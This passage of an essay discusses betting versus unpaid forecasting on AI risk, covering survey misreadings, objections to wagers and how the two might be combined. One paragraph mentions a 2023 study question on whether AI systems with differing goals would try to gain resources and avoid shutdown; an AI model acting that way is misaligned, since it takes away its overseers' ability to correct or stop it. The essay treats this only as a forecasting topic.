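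Readers can also mistake these predictions for probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers complained. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to disagree.

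### Objections to betting

Even a well-designed bet can draw attention away from things that are hard to measure. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in consciousness research, where rival scientists looking for a test that applies to every theory may settle for one that is peripheral to all of them.

The 2023 study had a similar difficulty. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. But the median participant in each group saw no value in a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of this. One participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce. Writing a question is still useful because it reveals the gap between the idea and the test, so people can improve the question or admit that they don't have a good test yet.

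Another objection is that betting favours confident and wealthy people. In the original growth bet, Andrew Ho supplied $200,000 of the $300,000 at stake, but that doesn't mean his opinion should count for twice as much as everyone else's combined. Poorer people need better odds to take the same risk, and people who see both sides of an argument may not bet at all. Low limits on stakes would help, as would donors who put up the money for people who can't afford to lose it. Neither would do much for cautious people, who may fear being publicly wrong more than losing a little money.

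People also treat a win as proof of a whole worldview, and they can do the same with results that nobody bet on. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people wondered whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the beginning of advanced superintelligence. The participants in the 2023 study had already said that such a result would hardly affect their estimates of catastrophe. Bettors could prevent some exaggeration by stating in their published terms how much the result would change their own estimates, although many readers will see only who won.

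Some people find it wrong to profit from a disaster. In July 2003, the US Department of Defense cancelled a planned market on Middle Eastern politics a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. Robin Hanson, who later proposed refuge tickets, had helped design it. One worry is that betting on deaths is disrespectful, and another is that it could give someone a reason to cause them.

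The second worry depends heavily on the size of the bet and who can take part. The few hundred dollars at stake between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker would not lead anyone to start a pandemic, but a large anonymous market might tempt someone who could cause or prevent a disaster. Life insurance has the same problem, so the law usually requires buyers to have a legitimate interest in the insured person's survival. A similar rule could bar employees of AI companies from betting on accidents at their own firms.

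The charge of disrespect is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on consequences. Giving the winnings to charity may help, and Moll has promised to do so if MacAskill wins. Rees said he hoped to lose his bet, and someone who bets on a disaster to warn people about it is not celebrating it. In a prepaid extinction bet, the pessimist's only extra gain from the disaster is release from a debt. People who still object can make the same prediction without betting money.

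### Wagers or unpaid forecasts

For most questions about AI risk, unpaid forecasts are probably more informative than wagers. They give exact probabilities without the distortions in betting odds, and they capture the views of people who worry about small risks but would never bet on them at even odds.

The main weakness of forecasts that aren't paid for accuracy is that people may not try very hard or may exaggerate for attention. The 2023 study paid participants by the hour and allowed only about ten minutes for most questions. A public score gives forecasters some reason to be careful, but only if they care about their reputation. A wager makes two people agree on exact terms and gives each a reason to look for problems in the wording. It is also easier for the public to understand than a table of Brier scores.

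Forecasts and bets work well together. A group could first give unpaid forecasts on a long list of questions and state how each answer would change their view of the risk. Pairs could then bet on the few questions where they disagree most and the answer matters to both. They would get results by 2030, although not on catastrophe itself. Even humanity reaching 2100 safely would be weak evidence, because that outcome is only about 1.25 times as likely under the sceptics' 0.12% forecast of catastrophe as under the concerned group's 20%.
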